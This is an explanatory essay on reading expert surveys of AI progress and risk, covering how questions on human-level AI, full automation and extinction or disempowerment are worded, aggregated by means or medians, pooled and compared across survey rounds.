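A correct sentence about such a forecast gives the date of the survey, the people who answered, the quantity they estimated, the people whose judgment will settle the question, and any assumption. For LEAP's AGI forecast, it could be:

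In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that they will agree by 2050, assuming they agree before 2100.

For the scenarios, the verb has to change, because the experts estimated a share of votes and not a chance:

In summer 2025, LEAP's experts predicted, on average, that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" from three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by the end of 2030.

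If a writer has room for only one number about AGI, "about a 40% chance by 2050 that most panelists will agree AGI exists" is better than "2050", as long as the writer adds that the 40% was calculated from two medians.

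## Comparing estimates of extinction and other catastrophes

ESPAI respondents answer two questions about how badly AI could turn out. In one, they assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they give the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of it:

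- The unrestricted version asks about this outcome as a result of future AI advances, with no time limit.
- The control version asks about the same outcome as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year version repeats the unrestricted one and adds "within the next 100 years".

| Median answer (respondents) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", assuming HLMI | 5% (559) | 5% (2,704) | – |
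| Unrestricted version | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) | 10% |
| Control version | 10% (162) | 10% (661) | – |
| 100-year version | Not asked | 5% (655) | – |

The 2024 figure comes from Portfolio.hu, which gives no separate medians for the other questions but does pool the three versions. Among the 1,489 people who answered any of them, the mean estimate was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% gave an estimate of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median estimate of 10% for the same 1,489 people.

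The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion changed much less. Respondents favor round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The share of all respondents to the three versions who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The mean for the unrestricted version rose by about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

AI Impacts lists the four medians for 2023 as 5%, 5%, 10% and 5%, without labels. The 10% median must belong to a question that at least half of the group answered with 10% or more. Grace and colleagues report that 51% did so for the control version, compared with 47% for the unrestricted version and 41% for the 100-year version. So in both years, the narrower question about control had the higher median.

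### A narrower event with a higher estimate

If people lose control of AI and this causes extinction, AI advances have caused it. The unrestricted version includes that future and others, such as one in which terrorists use a perfectly obedient AI to design a virus. By the rule for stricter questions, the control version's median should be no higher than the unrestricted version's.

Respondents do seem to take the other routes seriously. According to Portfolio.hu, about 70% of them in 2024 thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. For two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, the shares were 46% and 43%. (People can be concerned about a scenario without expecting it to end in extinction, so this is only a hint.)

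Naming a cause can raise an estimate because people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. Someone asked about "future AI advances causing human extinction" has to think of ways it could happen and may find none convincing, while someone asked about an inability to control advanced AI is given one to start from. Similarly, a deadly flood caused by an earthquake can seem more likely than a deadly flood from any cause. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. It is a logical error, but naming the cause may also help people notice a real danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

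But the ESPAI data are weak evidence that this happened. When AI Impacts first reported the result in 2022, it called the higher median for the version about control weird and suggested that it "might just be because different people got these questions", with the median close to the divide between 5% and 10%. In the larger 2023 sample, the shares who gave at least 10% differed by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eleven. Finding the same order in both years makes chance a little less likely as the explanation, but the 2022 survey had only about 150 people in each group.

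There is stronger evidence that respondents barely reacted to the restriction. In 2024, the mean answer was 18.3% for the unrestricted version and 18.2% for all three versions together. If half of the respondents saw the unrestricted version, as in 2023, the others averaged about 18.1%. Such similar averages would make sense if researchers thought that nearly every AI catastrophe of this size would happen through loss of control and within a century. They would also make sense if respondents saw the words "AI" and "extinction" and answered according to their general level of worry.

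### Extinction rated above "extremely bad"

A larger inconsistency appears between the two types of question. The "extremely bad" category should receive higher estimates than extinction or permanent disempowerment, because it surely includes both, along with other outcomes such as a lasting worldwide dictatorship run by people. The 2023 medians are both 5%, which seems consistent, but the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the unrestricted extinction question. Only 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the unrestricted version. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than three or four points between groups of this size.

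Only the "extremely bad" question assumes that HLMI will exist, so the two events aren't perfectly nested, but this can't explain much of the discrepancy. Suppose researchers think HLMI is 90% likely to be built eventually. If the chance of extinction or disempowerment is at most 9% with HLMI, those futures contribute at most $0.9\times9\%=8.1\%$ to the 16.2% total. The other 8.1 points would have to come from the 10% of futures without HLMI, so AI would have to destroy or disempower humanity in about 81% of them, which nobody is likely to believe.

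The answer format is a more likely cause. Some people write 50% in a single empty box when they mean that they have no idea. If they instead have to fill in five boxes that add up to 100%, they must spread their uncertainty over good outcomes too. A minority of 50% answers would raise the mean a lot but barely raise the median, which is the pattern in the data.

Grace and colleagues write that the similar answers "might suggest" that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or disempowerment. The means don't support this, because the mean probability was 9% for extremely bad outcomes but 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. Subtracting the second from the first to find the probability of other extremely bad outcomes would give a negative number.

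### Grace's argument across the versions

Katja Grace uses the three versions together to answer the common complaint that only about a quarter of respondents answered a question about extinction within 100 years. She argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that anyone who sees a 5% risk within a century, or a 5% risk from loss of control, must see at least a 5% risk from AI in general, with no time limit. At least half of each group answered 5% or more, so the median researcher must put the general risk at 5% or higher.

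In symbols, let $U$, $C$ and $H$ be the answers that one person would give to the unrestricted, control and 100-year versions. The argument needs

$$C\le U\quad\text{and}\quad H\le U$$

for nearly everybody. That is a premise about psychology as well as logic, because each person saw only one version and the argument assumes what they would have answered to another.

The time limit gives the premise some support. In 2023, 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% with the limit and 47% did without it. That is the order the premise implies, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large. The control version is evidence against the premise. If the premise held, the 51% of that group who answered 10% or more would also have answered at least 10% to the unrestricted version, so its median should have been 10% too. The actual median was 5%. Sampling error could explain such a narrow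 failure, but the gap between the answers for "extremely bad" outcomes and for extinction is too large for that, and Grace counts the "extremely bad" question among the four whose similar answers make the result robust. She also acknowledges in the same FAQ that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across wordings.

AI Impacts could test the premise more directly by counting the respondents who gave extinction a higher probability than an "extremely bad" outcome. Each respondent answered the "extremely bad" question and one version of the extinction question, so the count would show how common incoherent answers are.

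Grace doesn't need the premise for her conclusion, at least for the median. In 2023, a random half of the respondents, 1,321 people, saw the unrestricted version, and their median was 5%, so the complaint about small numbers doesn't apply. The 2024 respondents gave 10% to the same version. These answers show what ESPAI's respondents write when asked for a percentage, but not what they would answer in another format, such as odds.

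### Why "risk of extinction" is the wrong label

Grace and colleagues discuss these results under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", and many reports have also described them as estimates of extinction. But no ESPAI question has been about extinction alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction as the point when no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. A future in which eight billion people live comfortably but AI systems permanently make every important decision isn't extinction either, but a respondent could well count it as severe disempowerment.

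Respondents gave one probability covering both extinction and disempowerment without extinction. Without a separate question, nobody can divide the 2024 median of 10% between the two. Someone who answered 10% could have assigned almost all of it to extinction or almost none.

AI Impacts chose the broad wording to cover every future that would effectively be the end of humanity. Grace lists the resulting ambiguity among the survey's main limitations and sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. Some respondents named other outcomes in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. She adds that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so using "extinction" alone can mislead people about what to prevent as well as how likely extinction is. A headline writer who needs something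 shorter than "extinction or similarly severe disempowerment" could use "losing our future to AI" without claiming that researchers expect everyone to die.

### Other thresholds

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specifically about extinction caused by AI by 2100. Grace and colleagues report median estimates of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for experts on existential risk in general. The AI experts' figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%.

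In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that both groups roughly doubled their estimates when told to assume rapid AI progress.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. For each risk in their own field, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, meaning more than a million deaths, more than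 $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy.

| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (tournament) | – | – | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | – |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity (Forecasting Research Institute) | Experts 0.3%, superforecasters 0.1% | Experts 2%, superforecasters 0.88% | Experts 5%, superforecasters 2.4% | – |
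| Extinction or severe disempowerment (ESPAI 2024, unrestricted) | – | – | – | 10% |
| Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities (Delphi study) | 21.5% | – | – | – |

The Delphi figure is a mean and the others are medians. It also assumes no additional measures against AI risks. It falls to 12% with "pragmatic" measures.

The events that count deaths can be ordered by strictness as long as the date and the cause are the same. Extinction kills at least 10% of humanity, and the death of 10% of humanity is far more than a million deaths, so

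$$P(\text{extinction})\le P(\text{10\% die})\le P(\text{over a million die})\le P(\text{Delphi catastrophe})$$

The last step holds because the Delphi criteria also count financial and other harm. A stock market crash caused by AI could pass the $100 billion mark without killing anybody. The experts' published forecasts follow this order, at 3% and 5% by 2100, and 0.3% and 21.5% by 2030. The gap between the 2030 forecasts doesn't show that the two groups of experts disagree, because the Delphi criteria are much easier to meet. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about the tournament, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths for its catastrophe question.

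ESPAI's unrestricted question covers more than literal extinction, but its probability could be higher or lower than that of 10% of humanity dying. An engineered pandemic could kill a billion people without disempowering the survivors, and AI could permanently disempower everyone without killing anyone. The 5% that experts gave in 2026 for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 and the 5% median for ESPAI's unrestricted question in 2023 are therefore estimates of different risks, and the match doesn't confirm either one. The probabilities in ESPAI and the Delphi study could also fall in either order, because a million deaths in 2028 would count only in the Delphi study and extinction in 2060 would count only in ESPAI.

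Different groups can give very different estimates for the same outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly modified form of ESPAI's unrestricted question beforehand. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times ESPAI's 2023 median. The modification may have affected the answers, but the audience had also chosen to attend and was not a sample of AI researchers.

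Some percentages in this field are shares of researchers who hold a view, not probabilities of a catastrophe. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of 327 researchers from computational linguistics conferences agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Portfolio.hu mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, but someone can believe in a 10% risk of disaster and still worry more about disinformation.

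### Why the Delphi estimates can't be added

In the business-as-usual scenario, the experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the other six more than 5%. Added together, these come to at least

$$18\times10\%+6\times5\%=210\%$$

which can't be the probability of anything. The sum counts some futures several times. If AI helps somebody to make a biological weapon that kills two million people, Saeri and colleagues would accept the event under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". It might belong under "competitive dynamics" too, if a company had released the system too early because of a race with its rivals. For two risks, the correct calculation subtracts the overlap:

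$$P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)$$

The estimated chance of a catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The chance of at least one of these catastrophes is therefore 42.5% if they never occur together, and 21.5% if every weapons or cyberattack catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe.

Multiplying the chances of *avoiding* each catastrophe keeps the total below 100%, but it isn't a solution either. With 18 risks at 10% and six at 5%, it gives

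$$1-0.9^{18}\times0.95^{6}\approx 0.89$$

This is valid only if the risks are independent, meaning that a catastrophe from one doesn't make the others more likely. Weak regulation or a sudden jump in AI capabilities would raise many of the 24 risks at once. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't assess the joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

If the 24 averages came from one coherent forecaster, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be between 21.5% and 100%. This range is only approximate because the experts rated the risks in their own fields, so each average comes from a different group. To get a usable total, the researchers would have to ask everyone for the chance that AI causes *any* catastrophe of this size by 2030.

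## Combining answers to different questions

Someone with one date for HLMI and another for FAOL can report both, pool the answers into one forecast, or convert one date into the other. Grace and colleagues report them separately, with one curve for each question. This needs no further assumptions, and each date refers to the event described in its question. But anyone who wants a single date for "human-level AI" has to choose between them.

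Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 round pools the answers to different questions. AI Impacts published it on its website and recommended it to readers in a December 2024 blog post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance that automating "all tasks or occupations" will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

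### From 2,488 answers to one curve

The raw answers can't be pooled directly because respondents used two formats, and the fixed-years format covered different periods for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski therefore first fits a curve to each respondent's three answers, which gives that person's probability for every year.

Adamczewski replaces the gamma curves of the original analysis with "flexible" curves of his own design, which always pass through all three of a respondent's points. Where a gamma curve fits badly, it tends to match two of the points and miss the third. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted gamma curve put it at 99.98%. This reduced the chance of the event taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. But the original fitting rule minimizes squared differences between probabilities, so this counts as an error of about ten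 percentage points, no worse than 60% in place of 50%. The mathematics of the flexible curves is proprietary, but Adamczewski has published the fitted curves, so other people can check everything he does with them.

Next he gives the two questions equal weight. Otherwise, more than two-thirds of the pool would be answers about HLMI. He resamples the FAOL answers, drawing from them at random with repeats, until they count for as much as the HLMI answers. The repeats add no information, since the FAOL answers still come from only 774 people.

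Finally, he takes the median of all the probabilities for each year, and the resulting curve is the pooled forecast. He shades the middle half of the individual curves around it, and he is most confident about this change. For 2048, the shaded band runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, it runs from 25% to 100%.

### Mean against median

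The original analysis took the mean of the probabilities for each year. The mean and the median can differ greatly when the answers are skewed, with most close together and a few far off to one side. The example below uses five invented respondents.

| | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Respondent 2 | 5% | 55% | 95% |
| Respondent 3 | 2% | 40% | 90% |
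| Respondent 4 | 1% | 20% | 85% |
| Respondent 5 | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| **Mean** | 14% | 43% | 78% |
| **Median** | 2% | 40% | 90% |

For 2040, four people give 5% or less and one gives 60%, which raises the mean to 14% but leaves the median at 2%. For 2100, the outlier is the fifth respondent, whose answer of 20% pulls the mean below the median. The mean and median are close for 2060, where the answers are spread fairly evenly.

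Adamczewski found this pattern in the real answers for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four jobs he checked. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so it climbs more steeply. It looks more certain because it leaves out the minority at each end.

He chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same forecast whether one combines the curves vertically, by summarizing the probabilities for each year, or horizontally, by summarizing the years for each probability. With means, the two directions give different forecasts. He thinks the agreement between medians is probably a theorem and invites readers to send him a proof. There is a short proof for an odd number of steadily rising curves. The median probability for 2073 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the curves have reached 50% by 2073, which means that more than half of the 50% dates fall in 2073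 or earlier. That happens exactly when the median 50% date is 2073 or earlier. The same argument works for any other year and probability.

None of this makes the median the better forecast, and Adamczewski rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". The mean is the probability one should hold after deciding to trust one respondent picked at random. Someone preparing for early automation would probably want the mean of 14% in the table, because the median of 2% doesn't show that one of the five people thinks early automation is more likely than not.

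He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric version falls to 1.0%. This is attractive if someone who answers 0.1% has good reason to. But many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the result zero. One could replace these answers with less extreme ones, but the result then depends heavily on the replacement values.

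### How far each choice moved the dates

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL row is from Adamczewski's recalculation. His text and the journal paper give 2116 for the 50% date.)

Adamczewski calls the curves' effect on the combined forecast "minimal", even though he judges more than 15% of the original fits to be extremely poor. Using two other standard families of curves, or a fitting rule that penalizes misses near 0% and 100% more heavily, also changed the forecast little. He doesn't fully understand why the bad fits have so little effect, but suggests that most of the fits were acceptable.

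Pooling accounts for nearly all of the move in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. When he applies his method to each question separately, the 50% dates stay very close to the original ones.

The 80% date is stranger. At 2103, it is earlier than the 80% date for either question, although a mixture ought to lie between its ingredients. The median is responsible, as a calculation from the table shows. If one pools with equal weights but keeps the mean, the pooled probability is halfway between the two original curves:

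$$\bar F_{\text{pool}}(t)=\tfrac12\bar F_{\text{HLMI}}(t)+\tfrac12\bar F_{\text{FAOL}}(t)$$

In 2048, the HLMI curve is just above 50% and the FAOL curve just under 20%, so their mean would be roughly 35%. In 2110, the curves are at 80% and 50%, so their mean would be 65%. Adamczewski's median curve is at 20% in 2048 and has passed 80% by 2110. Switching from the mean to the median therefore took about 15 points off the chance of automation by 2048 and added at least 15 to the chance by 2110, though the new curves may account for a small part of these changes. His summary that automation by 2048 is "unlikely (20%)" depends as much on the choice of median as on the inclusion of FAOL.

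### One number will be quoted anyway

Adamczewski favors pooling because he thinks a single headline result will spread whatever the researchers do, and that offering two makes it easier for people to pick the one that suits their preconceptions. He accepts that separate results serve patient and sophisticated readers better.

As evidence, he checked 20 articles that cite the survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and 13 gave neither. Seven articles is a small sample, but if the choice of date in the six that gave only one had been random, with even odds, the chance of all six giving HLMI would have been one in 64.

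The count is stronger evidence for his claim that one number gets quoted than for his claim about preconceptions. If people chose whichever date suited them, some skeptic should have chosen the FAOL date, but nobody did. Three of the six articles have catastrophic or existential risk in their titles, so perhaps the survey is cited mostly by people to whom early dates matter. A more mundane explanation is that HLMI comes first in the paper's abstract and has always been the more prominent result. The summary of the 2022 round on AI Impacts' own wiki opens with the HLMI date and sets aside the data on the "conceptually similar" FAOL. The news site VentureBeat used the HLMI result in its headline about the 2023 round and mentioned FAOL only in the body of the article.

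A pooled date might not stop people from quoting one date and leaving out the others, since it gives them a third to choose from. The abstract of the 2023 paper gives the dates for HLMI and FAOL in neighboring sentences, but six of the seven articles left one out. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, but Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which covers the 2024 round, still gives separate dates for HLMI and FAOL and no combined date.

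Adamczewski argues for a single curve, which is easier to defend than a single date. He would rather not see 2073 in a headline, and urges people to give two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, so that readers can see the uncertainty.

### A date for which event?

The main objection to the pooled forecast is that it answers neither question. No respondent estimated when machines could do "all tasks or occupations", and that phrase has no reading that fits the number. If "or" means whichever comes first, a coherent forecaster's probability must be at least as high as the higher of the two, and if both must happen, it can be no higher than the lower one:

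$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le\min\{P(A),P(B)\}\le\max\{P(A),P(B)\}\le P(A\text{ or }B)$$

An average of $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ lies in the middle. Unless the two probabilities are equal, it is the probability of neither combination.

Adamczewski would answer that the survey describes a single event in two ways, so averaging makes sense because both answers estimate the same date. But averaging helps only if the two answers err in opposite directions. If respondents understood "every task" correctly and mistook FAOL for the end of paid work, the average keeps half of the resulting error. And if they had two different events in mind, as their late dates for automating the work of AI researchers suggest, the average is not a forecast of either one.

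The result also depends on how many versions of the question the organizers happened to write. For example, the mean-based pool for 2047 averages a probability of 50% for HLMI with one of 20%, rounded up, for FAOL.

| Versions in the pool | Chance by 2047 |
|---|---|
| One on tasks, one on occupations, equal weight | 35% |
| The same two, weighted by number of respondents | 41% |
| Two on tasks, one on occupations, equal weight | 40% |
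| One on tasks, two on occupations, equal weight | 30% |

The last two rows suppose that AI Impacts had written an extra version, and that it got the same answers as the existing version on the same subject. The forecast moves by ten points even though nobody has changed their mind. Equal weighting isn't neutral, because it relies on the questionnaire containing the right mix of wordings, and the organizers didn't design it for that purpose.

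People also tend to repeat pooled figures without saying which questions they combine. SMARTmania, for example, presents the people who answered ESPAI's three versions of the extinction question in 2024 as respondents to a single question. That does little harm, because the average answer hardly differed between the versions. But a reader who saw "2073" without that information could not tell that it combined two dates almost 70 years apart.

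Adamczewski has a good reply to anyone who rejects pooling on principle, which is that the published results already pool two sets of answers that disagree. Grace and colleagues combine answers from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which put HLMI 34 and 17 years away respectively. Anyone who rejects all pooling would therefore have to reject the 2047 date too. Adamczewski also says that combining things that are partly alike is normal in science, and that the separate results should remain available.

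The reply shows that pooling is a matter of degree, but combining question formats is less of a problem than combining HLMI with FAOL. Respondents in both formats read the same definition of HLMI, so their combined date is still a date for HLMI, even if it has other faults. HLMI is defined by tasks and FAOL by occupations, so it is unclear what event a date combining them refers to. The reply also gives a good reason to publish the results by format. For most purposes, it is better to quote the HLMI and FAOL dates separately, each with its criteria. The pooled curve is useful as a rough guide only to someone who accepts that HLMI and FAOL are the same event.

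### Converting one forecast into another

Conversion treats the two events as distinct and estimates how they are related. Suppose a survey asked only when machines will be able to do all office work, but a reader needs a date for all work, including physical work. The reader could convert the survey's answer using bridge questions, in which the same people answer both versions of the question, or using a forecast of the time between the two milestones.

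Subtracting one survey's median from another's can give the wrong figure for the gap, as in this invented example of three people who answered both questions.

| | Years until all office work | Years until all work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gia | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Hugo | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Iris | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Median | 20 | 65 | 5 |

Subtracting the medians gives a gap of 45 years, which none of the three expects. Two of them expect robots to follow office software within five years. But adding the median gap of 5 years to the median of 20 gives 25 years, far from the group's actual median for all work. Neither gap can replace the full set of paired answers. A group with more people like Hugo and fewer like Gia would need a different conversion, so the safe procedure is to convert each person's answers before summarizing them.

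The mean gap between people's answers to two questions always equals the difference between the mean answers. This is little help in practice, because a few people answer "never" or name a very distant date. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000.

The 69 years between the two dates in the 2023 ESPAI are even less suitable as a conversion factor. Different people answered the two questions, so we don't know any individual's gap, and a respondent with consistent views would have no such gap. Adding 69 years to another survey's date for "all tasks" would only carry over ESPAI's unexplained discrepancy.

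### A worked conversion

A forecast of the time between two milestones allows a sounder conversion between them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives one blogger's forecast of this kind. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then forecasts the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it is under 3 years and 50% that it is under 10.

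Adding the medians would put the second milestone at 2044. To convert the whole forecast, one goes through the possible AGI dates $x$ and asks, for each, how likely the gap is to be short enough:

$$P(\text{half of the jobs by }t)=\sum_{x\le t}P(\text{AGI in }x)\;P(\text{gap}\le t-x\mid\text{AGI in }x)$$

A small table is enough for a rough version. Four equally likely AGI dates, one from each quarter of his forecast, represent the whole forecast, and four equally likely gaps are chosen the same way. The exact values are invented but match the percentages he gave. If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, all 16 combinations are equally likely.

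| AGI arrives | Gap of 2 years | Gap of 7 years | Gap of 16 years | Gap of 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | 2034 | 2043 | 2067 |
| 2030 | 2032 | 2037 | 2046 | 2070 |
| 2039 | 2041 | 2046 | 2055 | 2079 |
| 2065 | 2067 | 2072 | 2081 | 2105 |

Only six of the 16 dates fall by 2044, so the chance by then is about 38%, not 50%. The median falls between 2046 and 2055, at about 2050. The simple sum is too early because a long delay at either stage is enough to make the final date late. Raising the 2065 or the 40 would not change the median.

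The converted date also depends on the assumption that the gap is unrelated to the AGI date. If late AGI always went with slow diffusion, as might happen if regulation delayed both, the medians would add up exactly and 2044 would be right. If late AGI went with fast diffusion, perhaps because firms had had longer to prepare, the middle of the list would move to the mid-2050s. Astral Codex Ten doesn't give separate gaps for early and late AGI, so the converted date is uncertain by about a decade even for one person whose forecasts are unusually explicit.

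### Surveys that contain a bridge

ESPAI has included a forecast of this second kind since 2016. Respondents assume that HLMI exists and estimate what follows. In the 2023 round, according to Grace and colleagues, the median chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. For a dramatic increase in the worldwide rate of technological progress, it was 20% and 80%. Together with the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, this gives a minimum for vastly better AI:

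$$P(\text{vastly better AI by }2077)\ \ge\ 0.5\times0.6=0.30$$

The true figure would be higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2047 and still be followed by vastly better AI before 2077. The calculation keeps the survey's assumption that science continues without disruption. It also treats a group average and a median as one person's beliefs, and assumes that the chance of vastly better AI within thirty years of HLMI is the same whether HLMI arrives early or late.

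The FAOL part of the questionnaire contains true bridge questions, because the same people gave dates for several individual jobs and then for FAOL. Researchers with the individual answers could calculate the gap between each person's dates for the automation of AI research and for FAOL, and use those gaps to convert the results of a survey that asked only about AI research into FAOL dates. They could also check how many respondents put FAOL earlier than a job they had just named as one of the last, which is impossible. Neither analysis needs a new survey, because Adamczewski includes the source data with his open code.

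LEAP could also help link answers to different questions. In the spring of 2026, its panelists forecast when AGI would arrive and when AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks. If the same people answered both questions, the Forecasting Research Institute can compare each person's two dates, but others can't do this from the published medians.

None of these data connect HLMI with FAOL. Asking a few hundred people both questions in random order would provide that link, but people who see both definitions may adjust their second date to match their first, which would make the gap smaller than it is between separate groups. The researchers should therefore also ask some people only one question and compare their answers with the first answers of people asked both. If the first answers for HLMI and FAOL still differed by decades while most individuals gave nearly equal dates for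 the two, a conversion based on the paired answers would be right only for people who had compared the definitions, which the thousands of earlier respondents could not do.

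## Learning from repeated questions and from forecasts that have come due

A change in a survey's forecast date can show that opinion has moved, even if the date itself is decades too late. If the wording of the FAOL question adds the same number of years to the answers in every round, subtracting one round's date from the next removes those years.

Let $A_r$ be the published date in round $r$, and $B_r$ the date that the whole field would give in answer to some fixed reference wording. The actual wording adds $w_r$ years, and the particular group of respondents adds $s_r$. Then

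$$A_2-A_1=(B_2-B_1)+(w_2-w_1)+(s_2-s_1)$$

Apart from chance, this equals the change in opinion if the wording effect is stable ($w_2=w_1$) and the respondents come from comparable populations ($s_2=s_1$).

### Thirteen years or about a third

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. By December 2024, the HLMI date had moved another 5 years earlier and the FAOL date another 18. If both questions are about the same event, and researchers changed their forecast of it by a single amount, then the effect of wording, in years, must have changed for at least one question.

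It may have been constant as a proportion, though. Suppose that the FAOL wording makes the event seem $k$ times as far away as it otherwise would. If the reference wording gives $Y_1$ years in one round and $Y_2$ in the next, the factor cancels when one divides instead of subtracting:

$$\frac{kY_2}{kY_1}=\frac{Y_2}{Y_1}$$

| Rounds | Years until HLMI | Change | Years until FAOL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
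| 2016 to 2022 | 45 to 38 | −16% | 120 to 142 | +18% |
| 2022 to 2023 | 38 to 24 | −37% | 142 to 93 | −35% |
| 2023 to 2024 | 24 to 18 | −25% | 93 to 74 | −20% |

Since 2022, the two questions have agreed quite closely in these terms. The expected wait fell by a little over a third in one round and by a fifth to a quarter in the next. A proportional effect is also plausible because the answer format had one in 2023, when the fixed-years respondents put HLMI twice as far away as the others. But it can't reconcile the changes from 2016 to 2022, when HLMI came closer and FAOL moved further away. For those years, the survey doesn't even establish the direction. (The 120 years come from the 2016 date of 2136 in the 2025 paper by Grace and colleagues. With 2138, the rise would be 16%.)

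The move in 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared the fixed-probabilities answers from the two rounds using Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing means. The p-value was 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for FAOL. The mixture of formats can't explain the move either. In 2023, even respondents given the format that produces later dates put HLMI at 2057, which is earlier than the 2060 from both formats combined the year before. The five-year move to 2042 is less certain, because Portfolio.hu reports it without a margin of error.

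### Whether the wording effect stayed the same

The easiest way to keep a wording effect stable between surveys is to repeat the question word for word. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of that round's questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. But people can still interpret the same words differently over time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so people who would earlier have pictured a factory robot when they read "unaided machines" may have thought of a chatbot instead.

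Organizers who want to change a question can give the new version to half of the sample and see whether the answers differ. AI Impacts did this in 2023 with a question on how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Earlier respondents had seen four examples of such research, and a random half of the 2023 respondents saw a fifth, about bias. The added example made no difference to the answers, so the results remain comparable across years. The share who wanted more priority for safety research was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio.hu, 72% in 2024.

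A median can stay the same while other summaries of the same answers change. The median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. By these two measures, researchers became less worried over the same period that they came to expect HLMI much sooner.

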